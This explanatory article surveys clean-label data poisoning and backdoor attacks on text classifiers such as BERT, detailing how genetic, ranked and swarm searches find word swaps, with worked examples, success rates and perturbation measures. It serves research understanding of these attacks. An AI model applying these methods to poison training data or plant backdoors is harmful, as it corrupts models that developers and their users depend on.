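# Poisoning text classifiers with searched word substitutions

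## What is the difference between fooling a text classifier and poisoning it?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam for email, or positive and negative for film reviews. Developers train it on texts that people have already labelled. An attacker can fool a trained classifier by rewording a text until the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker can also tamper with the training texts so that the classifier learns something its developers never intended, which security researchers call data poisoning. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups combined the two. They reworded texts using a search meant for fooling trained classifiers, which swaps words for near-synonyms and checks how the classifier's output changes. They then put the reworded texts into the training set with their correct labels.

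### From a review to a probability

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a short film review. The reviewer calls the film hokey and the writing second-rate, then admits that the film was enjoyable, the cast is great and the music is a nice touch. Most people would consider the review positive overall.

A classifier computes with numbers, so it first turns the review into some. The textbook's toy classifier uses six: the count of words from a list of positive words (3), the count from a list of negative words (2), whether the word "no" occurs (1), the count of first- and second-person pronouns (3), whether there is an exclamation mark (0), and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19). Training gives each number a weight, which says how strongly it counts for or against "positive". With the textbook's weights and a constant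 of 0.1, the sum comes to

z = 2.5·3 − 5.0·2 − 1.2·1 + 0.5·3 + 2.0·0 + 0.7·4.19 + 0.1 = 0.833

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1. Here it gives a probability of 0.70 for "positive", and therefore 0.30 for "negative". The classifier outputs the class with a probability above 0.5, which is "positive".

The decision boundary is the line in a classifier's input space where its predicted class changes. Here it consists of all inputs for which z is zero. The film review lies 0.833 above it, a small margin when a single positive word is worth 2.5.

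Most of the experiments on poisoned text use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which needs no word lists. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021), BERT maps the whole sentence to one vector, and a further layer turns the vector into a score z_k for each class k. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, giving class k a probability of e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, so the boundary lies wherever the top two classes tie. An attacker can't work out the boundary's position from the model's millions of weights and has to find it by trying out texts.

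### Before training or after it

Somebody who wants the toy classifier to label the film review negative needs to change only one word. Replacing "great" with a near-synonym missing from the positive list, such as "splendid", reduces the count of positive words from 3 to 2. This lowers z to −1.667 and the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to 0.16. The reworded review is an adversarial example, meaning an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it while people still read it as the original class. BERT is far less crude than a word list, but it too can respond very differently to two words that a reader treats as interchangeable.

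The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) puts adversarial examples at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. In practice, the two differ in what the attacker can access. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a competitor's email to be marked as spam. The retailer can't use adversarial examples because it can't reword the competitor's messages. But it can send its own emails to people inside an organisation, and those emails may end up in the data that trains the organisation's spam filter.

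Damage from poisoning also lasts longer. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, and the change remains until someone repairs the model or retrains it on cleaner data. An adversarial example leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't affect how the model classifies later texts.

### Three things a poisoner may want

One aim of poisoning is to make the classifier less accurate. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker fills messages labelled as spam with words from legitimate email. After training on them, the filter gives legitimate email a high spam score. The owner will probably notice, since the filter's accuracy on ordinary email falls. Large neural networks are also harder to degrade in this way, because they can memorise a few odd training examples and still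 do well on clean data (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*).

A subtler attacker wants one particular test sentence misclassified and all others classified as before. The film review, for example, would come out negative with its wording unchanged. Gan and colleagues brought this attack to text by adding training sentences that readers would agree belong to the attacker's class, but whose BERT vectors lie close to that of the chosen sentence. They call the result a "triggerless backdoor", which is confusing because a backdoor usually depends on a trigger.

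In the usual sense, a backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model output the attacker's chosen class, called the target class, whenever a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a style. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) describes a sentiment classifier that called negative reviews positive whenever they contained the word "screenplay". Other experiments use a meaningless string such as "cf". In *Kallima*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) also tried a trigger with no fixed wording. They translated texts into Chinese and back, which made the texts markedly more formal. A backdoor takes more effort, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later insert it into each text that is to be misread, but the attacker can use it on any text.

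Routine accuracy checks give little warning of a backdoor or of an attack on a single sentence. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE* that ordinary test data do not contain the backdoor's trigger, and that the single-sentence attack affects only one input.

### Flipped labels and clean labels

Label flipping is the simplest way to plant a backdoor. The attacker takes negative reviews, inserts "cf" into each and relabels them as positive. The reviews are still negative in wording, so the model can use "cf" to fit the false label.

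Label flipping leaves plainly wrong labels, which a defender can find with little effort. Turner and colleagues showed this on images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. When they inspected the 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least probable, about 20 were poisoned. Label flipping also requires the attacker to control the labels, and a developer who has all the data relabelled undoes the attack without even knowing about it.

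In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned text carries the label a human reader would give it. To plant the same backdoor, the attacker adds "cf" to reviews that really are positive, such as the one about the hokey but enjoyable film, and leaves their labels alone. Relabelling the data no longer helps the developer, because the labels are already correct, and a filter that looks for mismatches between text and label won't catch these texts either. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, note that the attacker can slip such texts into an unlabelled pool and let the developer's own annotators label them. Han and colleagues cite an image trial in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were intact. That figure can't be assumed to hold for text, where a stray "cf" or an odd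 synonym is visible.

The idea comes from image research. Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term "clean-label" in 2018 for attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen image, and Turner and colleagues extended the approach to backdoors a year later. Work on text has been slower, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists clean-label backdoors for text as underexplored.

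One reason is that correctly labelled poison, used as it stands, hardly works. The toy classifier shows why. Give it a seventh input, equal to 1 if "cf" occurs and 0 otherwise, with a weight that starts at zero. The usual training rule changes each weight in proportion to

(correct answer − predicted probability) × input value

where the correct answer is 1 for a text labelled positive. For the film review with "cf" added, the push on the new weight is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. As training goes on and the classifier becomes surer of the review, the push fades, and at a predicted probability of 0.99 it is down to 0.01. Now take a negative review that the attacker has relabelled as positive, and suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.05. The push is 0.95, and it stays large for as long as the rest of the review counts against the label. The ordinary words of a correctly labelled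 review already account for its label, so there is little left for the trigger to explain.

Turner and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack worked more than half the time for only one class, even when a quarter of the target class carried the trigger. For text, Gupta and Krishna report that it needs eight to ten times as many poisoned examples as label flipping. This is why searched word swaps are of interest. If the attacker first rewords the review so that the model no longer recognises it as positive, the trigger again helps the model predict the label.

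### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker who can submit inputs has query access. With query access to a finished classifier, the attacker may receive a probability for every class or only the predicted class, and tries to use few queries.

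A poisoner, by contrast, cannot query the victim's model, because it does not exist yet when the poison goes in. The attacker instead trains or downloads a surrogate model, searches against that, and relies on the altered texts having a similar effect on the victim's model. The attacker can reasonably expect this because different models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries. The attacker can also query the surrogate as often as computing time allows and see every probability it returns.

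How much else the attacker knows varies from paper to paper, and it matters when comparing results:

- Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's network and its parameters but has not seen the training data. This is plausible where developers build on a public, pre-trained network.
- Chen and colleagues give the attacker part of the training data and no information about the victim's architecture or training procedure. Their surrogates are BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT.
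- Gupta and Krishna attack a BERT classifier using surrogates built on RoBERTa, a close cousin. For two of their three datasets they simply downloaded the surrogate from a public repository.
- Gan and colleagues assume the most among the text attacks. Their surrogate is a BERT model trained on the original training set, their victims are BERT models as well, and the attacker must know the exact test sentence in advance.

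All of them assume that the attacker can get texts into the training set. This is realistic for data that developers collect from the web. Han and colleagues cite work showing that somebody could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains that it pointed to.

### Measures and datasets

Attack success rate, one of two numbers used to describe a poisoned model, is the share of attempted test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. To measure it for a backdoor, researchers insert the trigger into test texts from the other classes and count how many the model assigns to the target class. For an attack on a single sentence, they repeat the attack with many different sentences (300 in the work of Gan and colleagues). The backdoor rate is above zero even without poisoning, because an unpoisoned model misclassifies some negative reviews as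 positive.

Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary test data, and the attacker wants it to match the accuracy of an unpoisoned model. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 92.04% when the model was not poisoned and 91.60% when it had a working backdoor.

Comparing poisoning rates across papers takes care, because some papers report the share of the whole training set that is poisoned and others the share of the target class alone. Poisoning 10% of the target class poisons 5% of a balanced training set with two classes and 2.5% of one with four.

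The same few datasets recur throughout this research:

- SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds short passages from film reviews, positive or negative. It circulates in two sizes: Chen and colleagues trained on 6,920 texts and Gupta and Krishna on 60,614, so one percent of the training set means 69 texts in one paper and 606 in the other.
- IMDB holds 50,000 complete film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, positive or negative, and they are much longer than the texts in SST-2.
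- AG's News holds headlines and short descriptions of news stories in four classes (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech). *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) gives 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing.
- OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, holds over 14,000 English tweets, which Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 6*, used for a public competition. The poisoning experiments use only its first task, telling offensive posts from the rest.

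## How does a search find word swaps that change a classifier's answer?

To make a surrogate model misclassify a positive review that people still read as positive, a poisoner has to find the right words to swap. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, searched for these swaps with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts, combines the better ones and changes them at random. Other groups have since found faster searches, and a 2026 study used the genetic algorithm again.

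### Why the attacker has to try out words

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow a gradient. Each pixel is a number that can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it increases the classifier's error. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in those directions, and people see the same picture.

BERT turns each word into a vector, and an attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient for those vectors. But Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* that the gradient applies to the vectors, not the words themselves. A small step away from the vector for "great" ends at a point that belongs to no word. Reaching the nearest real word takes a much longer step, and the gradient is only reliable for short ones. Changing every word at once,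 as image attacks do with pixels, would also wreck the grammar.

Gradients can still help identify which word to replace. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared using gradients with a cruder test that hides or deletes each word in turn and checks the classifier's output. The cruder test did as well or better in 12 of 15 comparisons, and it doesn't require the model's weights.

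So the attacker searches by trial, and there is a lot to try. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1

If each of 20 words in a text can be kept or replaced with one of eight substitutes, there are about 1.2 × 10^19 possible versions. Checking them all at a thousand texts a second would take nearly 400 million years. Checking only a few swaps is manageable, since the same text has 160 versions with one word changed and 12,160 with two, but the number rises to 583,680 with three. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, note that finding the smallest set of swaps that changes the classifier's answer is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Practical searches therefore look for a set that works, even if it isn't the smallest.

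Swapping words at random works poorly. Yang and colleagues fooled BERT on almost 90% of IMDB reviews by searching for which words to change, and they changed 4.5 words on average. When they swapped words at random instead, BERT kept its answer on more than 90% of the rewordings in over 90% of the sets they sampled. Rewordings that fool the model are spread widely among the possible ones but make up a small share of them.

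### Candidates, constraints, search and goal

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library with 16 published attacks, divides every attack into four parts. A transformation proposes candidate words. Constraints remove candidates that would spoil the text, for instance by replacing a noun with a verb. A search method determines which of the remaining swaps to try, and in what order. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, usually by changing the predicted class, and ends the search if it has.

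Candidate words come from several sources. WordNet, a hand-made dictionary database, lists synonyms. HowNet, another database, labels words with basic units of meaning, and attacks that use it treat words with the same labels as interchangeable. Other attacks take words whose vectors lie close together, or use BERT to predict which words would fit. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses a sentence about a woman breaking a pie dish to show how much the lists differ. WordNet has no substitute for "pie". Word vectors, filtered by a language model, give "tart", "pizza" and "cake", but also "shoemaker". HowNet gives more than 60 words, including "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn".

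A more generous list of candidate swaps raises any search's success rate. Yoo and colleagues ran the same simple search against BERT on reviews from the business-rating site Yelp, changing only the source of candidate words and the checks that went with it. The search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with word vectors, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if their searches allowed the same swaps.

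Loose constraints can also let an attack succeed by changing what the text means. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) includes a review that calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". The attack replaced "hardly" with "just", and the classifier's prediction went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. The new wording is more favourable to the film, so the classifier was arguably right to change its answer. When the researchers tightened the constraints to match human judgement, the attack failed on eight of ten randomly chosen texts.

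### The genetic algorithm, step by step

Alzantot and colleagues take their candidate replacements from GloVe, a public set of word vectors. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar GloVe vectors, even if they are opposites like "expensive" and "inexpensive". An attack that swapped one for the other would change the meaning of the text.

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, had already found a repair. They adjust the finished vectors so as to make a sum of three penalties as small as possible. If d is the distance between two words, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, the penalties are

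- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of antonyms, which pushes them apart until their vectors are at right angles;
- d for each pair of synonyms, which pulls them together;
- max(0, d_new − d_old) for each pair of words that were close to begin with, which stops old neighbours from drifting apart.

The synonym and antonym pairs come from WordNet and a database of paraphrases. Before the adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included the antonyms "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards, the five were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", which contain no antonyms, though "afford" is not really a synonym.

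The attack uses these vectors in a routine called Perturb, which changes one word of a text:

1. It picks a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. Words with many close neighbours have a higher chance.
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours and drops any at a distance above 0.5. (Here the distance is the ordinary straight-line one.)
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and has a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, rate the fit. It keeps the best four.
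4. It runs the classifier on the text with each of the four and keeps the one that gives the wrong class the highest probability.

Alzantot and colleagues call that wrong class the target label, which is different from a backdoor's target class. If a poisoner wants a trigger to make the classifier answer "positive", the target class is "positive". The poisoner rewords positive reviews, and the search pushes the classifier's answer on them towards "negative", the target label.

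The search begins by applying Perturb to the original text 60 times, which gives 60 versions with one word changed in each. It then scores each version's fitness, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. If the classifier assigns the fittest version to the wrong class, the search returns that version and ends.

If no version has changed the classifier's answer, the search builds a new generation. It keeps the fittest version unchanged and fills the other 59 places with children. To make each child, it draws two parents with probability proportional to their fitness, then takes the word at each position from either parent with equal probability (crossover). Perturb then changes one word of the child (mutation). The search runs for at most 20 generations. It counts as a failure if no version has changed the answer by then, or if the successful version has too many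 altered words.

Crossover can combine useful swaps from separate texts into one text. In the toy classifier from the previous section, if two swaps each lower the sum z, making both lowers it further. Words interact in more complicated ways in BERT, but useful swaps still tend to have a larger effect together, which is enough for the search to make progress.

### One generation on a short review

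The probabilities in this example are invented, and the population is four instead of 60. The review is "A funny film with a great cast, a clever script and a lovely final scene." The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.08.

Suppose Perturb picks "funny", and the language model leaves four candidates. The probability of "negative" is 0.05 with "hilarious", 0.12 with "amusing", 0.15 with "humorous" and 0.30 with "comical". Perturb keeps "comical". Three more calls on the original review complete the population:

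| Swap | Probability of "negative" | Chance in each draw of a parent |
|---|---|---|
| funny → comical | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| clever → crafty | 0.26 | 32.5% |
| great → terrific | 0.14 | 17.5% |
| film → movie | 0.10 | 12.5% |

No version has reached 0.5, so the search continues. The version with "comical" passes into the next generation unchanged. To fill the next place, the search happens to draw the versions with "comical" and "crafty" as parents. They differ at two positions, so the child may get both swaps, only "comical", only "crafty", or neither, each with a one in four chance. Suppose it gets both, which brings "negative" to 0.47. Perturb then picks "lovely", and the best of its four candidates is "cute", which brings "negative" to 0.56.

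When the search scores the new generation, the classifier puts this child in a different class, so the search returns it: "A comical film with a great cast, a crafty script and a cute final scene." Most readers would still call the review positive. Three of its 15 words have changed, which is the 20% limit Alzantot and colleagues set for film reviews.

A search that kept only one text might have started with "movie" and used one of its three swaps with almost no effect. With a population of texts, a weak first swap does little harm, because a version that contains it will probably have few descendants.

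### How often it works, and what readers think

Alzantot and colleagues first attacked a classifier of IMDB film reviews built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. They used 1,000 reviews that it classified correctly, each limited to 100 words. The genetic algorithm changed the predicted class of 97% of them. A greedy baseline that applied Perturb repeatedly to one text changed 52% and altered more words.

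They also attacked a model trained on SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Given a pair of sentences, the model predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the second sentence, and it succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs. These second sentences average nine words, so the 25% limit on changed words allowed about two swaps. In one case, replacing only "runner" with "racer" changed the model's answer from "follows" (86% confidence) to "contradicts" (43%).

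Other experiments have found success rates below 97%. Zang and colleagues ran the same search against BERT and succeeded on 87.5% of IMDB reviews and 66.2% of the much shorter SST-2 texts. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) attacked RoBERTa with a faster variant of the search and succeeded on only 38.2% of 170 film reviews (*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*). The classifier, text length and permitted swaps all differ between these experiments, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the stronger models.

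For clean-label poisoning, the reworded text must also still fit its label. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 of their altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average of 2.23. That is near the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though the paper calls the difference small.

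Word swaps are more likely to change the correct label of a short text. Zang and colleagues had people label 200 altered SST-2 texts for each attack. For the genetic search against BERT, people gave 74.5% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 90% of unaltered texts. A poisoner who used such texts without checking them would add a fair number of wrong labels, and the attack would no longer be strictly clean-label.

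People don't seem to be better than software at finding these swaps. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to swap words in reviews while watching the classifier's output. They changed its answer on 48.8% of the reviews, but independent readers found that only 58% of those altered reviews kept their original sentiment, against 86% for the genetic search. The workers needed far fewer queries, though, about 11 per success.

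### Ranking the words first

The genetic algorithm uses many queries on words that barely affect the classifier's answer. Each generation compares up to four candidates for each of about 60 texts, which takes up to about 240 queries, and a full run takes thousands.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, find the important words first. They hide each word in turn behind a mask and measure how far the score of the correct class falls:

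importance of a word = score of the full text − score with the word masked

The search then works down the list, starting with the most important word. A second copy of BERT, not trained for the classification task, proposes substitutes. Its input is the whole sentence with the original word still in place, because with the word masked it could just as easily suggest "dog" as "cat" in "I like the cat". For sentiment, the search uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, which BERT doesn't separate from synonyms. If a candidate changes the predicted class, the search stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's score the most and moves on to the next word.

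On IMDB, this search cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, using 454 queries per review. The genetic algorithm left accuracy at 45.7% and used 6,493 queries per review, though Li and colleagues tried it on only 50 reviews because it was slow. The order in which the search tries words also matters. On a set of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, accuracy fell to 7.9% when the search started with the most important words, to 20.2% when it tried words in random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important.

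Running so many queries takes time, even on the attacker's own surrogate. Li and colleagues measured 16 seconds per IMDB review for their ranked search and 2,582 seconds for the genetic search. At those speeds, rewording 250 reviews, or 1% of the IMDB training set, would take a little over an hour with the ranked search and more than a week with the genetic search. Better software can narrow this gap. Morris and colleagues made the genetic search five times faster just by storing the classifier's answers, since the same texts come up repeatedly.

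Human judges labelled 91% of the original IMDB reviews correctly and 85% of the altered ones. On the sentence pairs, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

### Swarms, and a comparison on equal terms

Zang and colleagues kept the population but replaced the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocks of birds. Each of the 60 "particles" is a version of the text. The search records each particle's best version so far and the best version found by any particle. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the overall best. It copies mostly from its own best early on, which keeps the particles varied, and mostly from the overall best later, which makes them converge. The search may then swap a word at random, but this becomes less likely as more of the text changes and stops once half the words are different.

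When all three searches used WordNet candidates, the swarm search changed BERT's answer on 96.2% of IMDB reviews, the genetic algorithm on 92.9% and the greedy search on 73.0%. Switching the swarm search to HowNet's longer candidate lists raised its rate to 98.7%. The same switch raised its rate more on SST-2, from 80.9% to 91.2%.

Yoo and colleagues ran a wider comparison, holding the candidates and constraints fixed. They included beam search, which tries every possible single swap, keeps the best few texts (here eight), tries every further swap on those, and so on. These are their results against BERT, with candidates from counter-fitted vectors and strict limits on changes of meaning:

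| Search method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Short film reviews: success | Short film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking words by masking | 33.2% | 187 | 17.8% | 28 |
| Beam search | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

Query counts are averages per successful attack. On the short reviews, three different methods reach the same 21.8% success rate, which suggests that few texts have a permitted rewording that works and all three searches find most of those that exist. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in only one of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source, and it used more queries in 11 of them. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts and beam search for short ones. By 2020 there was little technical reason to prefer the genetic algorithm,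 and a poisoning attack that uses it would probably work as well with a simpler search.

### GAversary, a genetic search from 2026

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, return to the genetic algorithm with a system called GAversary, which mainly changes how candidate words are found. To replace "jumped" in "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", Alzantot and colleagues look up words whose vectors are close to the vector for "jumped". GAversary instead hides "jumped", estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words closest to that estimate. Like Alzantot and colleagues' method, it then keeps the candidate that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong class.

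GAversary also drops most of the safeguards. It doesn't use a language model to check whether a replacement word fits, and it doesn't limit how far the meaning or part of speech may shift. The initial texts contain up to five swaps each instead of one. To save memory, GAversary stores each version as a list of positions and replacement words rather than as a full text. The paper's text gives a population of 60 and 20 generations, but its table gives a population of 20 and 30 generations.

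Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and A2T, two attacks that rank words. BAE takes its candidates from BERT, and A2T ranks words by gradient. They used three classifiers and two datasets, and the table gives accuracy before and after each attack for three of the six combinations. WordCNN is a small network that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time.

| Classifier and texts | Before | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
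|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, short film reviews | 76.83% | 44.28% | 27.58% | 5.82% |
| BERT, short film reviews | 84.24% | 59.76% | 36.49% | 19.51% |
| BERT, AG's News | 95.14% | 82.86% | 81.55% | 73.17% |

GAversary lowers the classifier's accuracy the most in every row, but it changes nearly twice as many words as BAE or A2T. Against BERT on film reviews, it needed about 133 queries per text, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T, but its total running time was only about 5% longer than BAE's.

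The comparison leaves out Alzantot and colleagues' own algorithm, so it can't show whether candidates chosen by context are better than near-synonyms. No one asked readers whether the altered texts kept their labels. The printed examples vary in quality. "Tears" becomes "crying" and "final frontier" becomes "ultimate frontier", but "over the screen" becomes "over per screen". In news stories, all three attacks sometimes replace names, for example Melbourne with another Australian city, because city names occur in similar contexts. Changing the city in a sports story wouldn't change its label, but a reader who knew the facts might notice.

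All three classifiers are small by 2026 standards. Singh and colleagues mention large language models only as a possible source of better candidates, which would require more computation.

### Where the search stops

The genetic, ranked and swarm searches described here all stop at the first change of class. This makes sense for fooling a finished model, since further swaps would use more queries and damage the text without any benefit. Stopping there also means the returned text often lies just past the decision boundary. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and making a few similar swaps moved a review from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive.

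However, the rule does not guarantee a narrow margin, because a single word can move a text far past the decision boundary. Morris and colleagues show a BERT classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive, but 100% negative when "spotless" replaces "perfect".

In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) describe an attacker who sees only the predicted class, not probabilities, and so can't measure progress until the class changes. The attack therefore gets the text misclassified first, by swapping words for random synonyms in up to 30% of the text, and then works back toward the original. It restores original words one at a time for as long as the text stays misclassified. A genetic algorithm then searches for versions closer in meaning to the original, discarding any that the classifier gets right.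 Its fitness score is similarity to the original, measured by a separate model that compares sentences.

Despite having less information, this attack succeeded against BERT on 98.9% of IMDB reviews. The last two stages do the most to preserve the text. About a fifth of the words had changed after the random swaps alone, but only about 3% were different at the end. Human evaluators gave 96% of the sampled IMDB texts their original label. The search is longer, though, running for up to 100 rounds and continuing after the text has already fooled the classifier.

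Mathai and colleagues use a genetic search that continues after it first changes the classifier's answer. It scores each text on how far the classifier's probability has moved, how many words are unchanged, and how close the meaning is to the original. The search runs until the population of texts stops changing or for 60 rounds, then picks the text with the best balance of similarity and fluency.

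Where the search stops matters more to a poisoner than to someone fooling a finished model, because the victim will train a different model with a slightly different boundary. A text that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the victim's. Li and colleagues tested this with IMDB reviews altered to fool one of three models (an LSTM and two sizes of BERT). The other two models still classified 71% to 87% of them correctly. Zang and colleagues tested BERT on texts that the genetic algorithm had altered to fool an LSTM, and BERT classified 82% correctly on IMDB and 71% on SST-2.

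Those models were already trained on clean data, so the figures don't measure what the texts would do inside a training set. But a change of class on the surrogate often fails to carry over to another model, even between two sizes of BERT. An attacker could get a wider margin by searching until the surrogate gives the wrong class a probability of, say, 0.9, but that would usually take more swaps and make it more likely that the text no longer fits its label.

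## How large is a change when the unit is a word?

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their words differ. One-for-one swaps leave the length alone, so the Hamming distance between a review and its altered version is the number of changed words, k. Dividing by the number of words in the text, n, gives the perturbation rate:

perturbation rate = k / n

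For the altered review in the previous section's example, k = 3 and n = 15, which gives a rate of 20%.

The count k doesn't measure how far each word has moved. Alzantot and colleagues' Perturb routine can pick a word it has already replaced and look for neighbours of the replacement. Two steps can therefore take a word further from the original than the limit of 0.5 allows in one step, while k stays at 1. The versions of published attacks in Morris and colleagues' software library forbid changing the same word twice.

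### Equal counts, unequal changes

The previous section's swap of "spotless" for "perfect" reversed BERT's answer but hardly changed the meaning. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives another one-word swap that fools BERT. The original review praises "a good film with a solid pedigree" on both sides of the camera. The paper's attack, TAMPERS, replaces "good" with "harmless". This changes only one word in 17, a perturbation rate of 5.9%, but "harmless" is faint praise, and some readers would no longer call the review positive.

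An older attack, TextFooler, changed five words of the same sentence. Its version begins "A better film with a stable pedigree both in newsweek of and". This is partly nonsense, but it praises the film more clearly than the one-word version does. A clean-label poisoner, who needs the text to keep its label, might therefore prefer the five-word version.

Swaps also differ in their effect on the model. In the previous section's invented example, replacing "film" with "movie" raised the probability of "negative" by two percentage points, while replacing "funny" with "comical" raised it by 22.

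Whether a swap changes the correct label also depends on the task. Zang and colleagues give the example of replacing "she" with "he". This would not change the sentiment label, but if the classifier has to identify gender, the new text belongs to the other class, so the attack fails.

### Edit distance, similarity and perplexity

Researchers use three other measures alongside the word count.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It measures spelling, so turning "hire" into "fire" takes one edit and turning "film" into "movie" five.

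Sentence-embedding similarity uses a separate model to map each text to a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or a similar function of that angle, and identical texts score 1. The score is meant to capture similarity in meaning, but it depends on what the embedding model has learned.

Perplexity measures fluency. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the perplexity of a text is

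(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. A single swap also affects this measure less in a longer text. Suppose a swap makes one word a thousand times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Perplexity then rises by 41% in a 20-word text but by only 3.5% in a 200-word text.

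These measures can rank attacks in different orders. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on a classifier that distinguishes machine-generated text from human writing. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, BERT-ATTACK is the ranked search from the previous section, and GREATER-A is the paper's own attack. FastTextDodger and ABP are other attacks that query the classifier.

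| Attack | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 4.7% | 0.949 | 37.9 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.8% | 0.940 | 36.2 |
| GREATER-A | 7.3% | 0.951 | 35.2 |
| FastTextDodger | 13.3% | 0.919 | 76.2 |
| ABP | 14.6% | 0.871 | 39.6 |

PWWS changes the fewest words, but GREATER-A best preserves meaning and fluency. FastTextDodger preserves meaning better than ABP but damages fluency far more. Small differences in the table mean little, because the attacks succeeded on different shares of the texts, from 61% to 97%.

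An attack can also score better on a measure that it already uses as a filter. On IMDB, Zhao and colleagues found that TextFooler changed 8.7% of words and PWWS 5.1%, yet TextFooler's texts scored higher on similarity (91.4% against 87.9%). They measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses to reject candidates that differ too much from the original.

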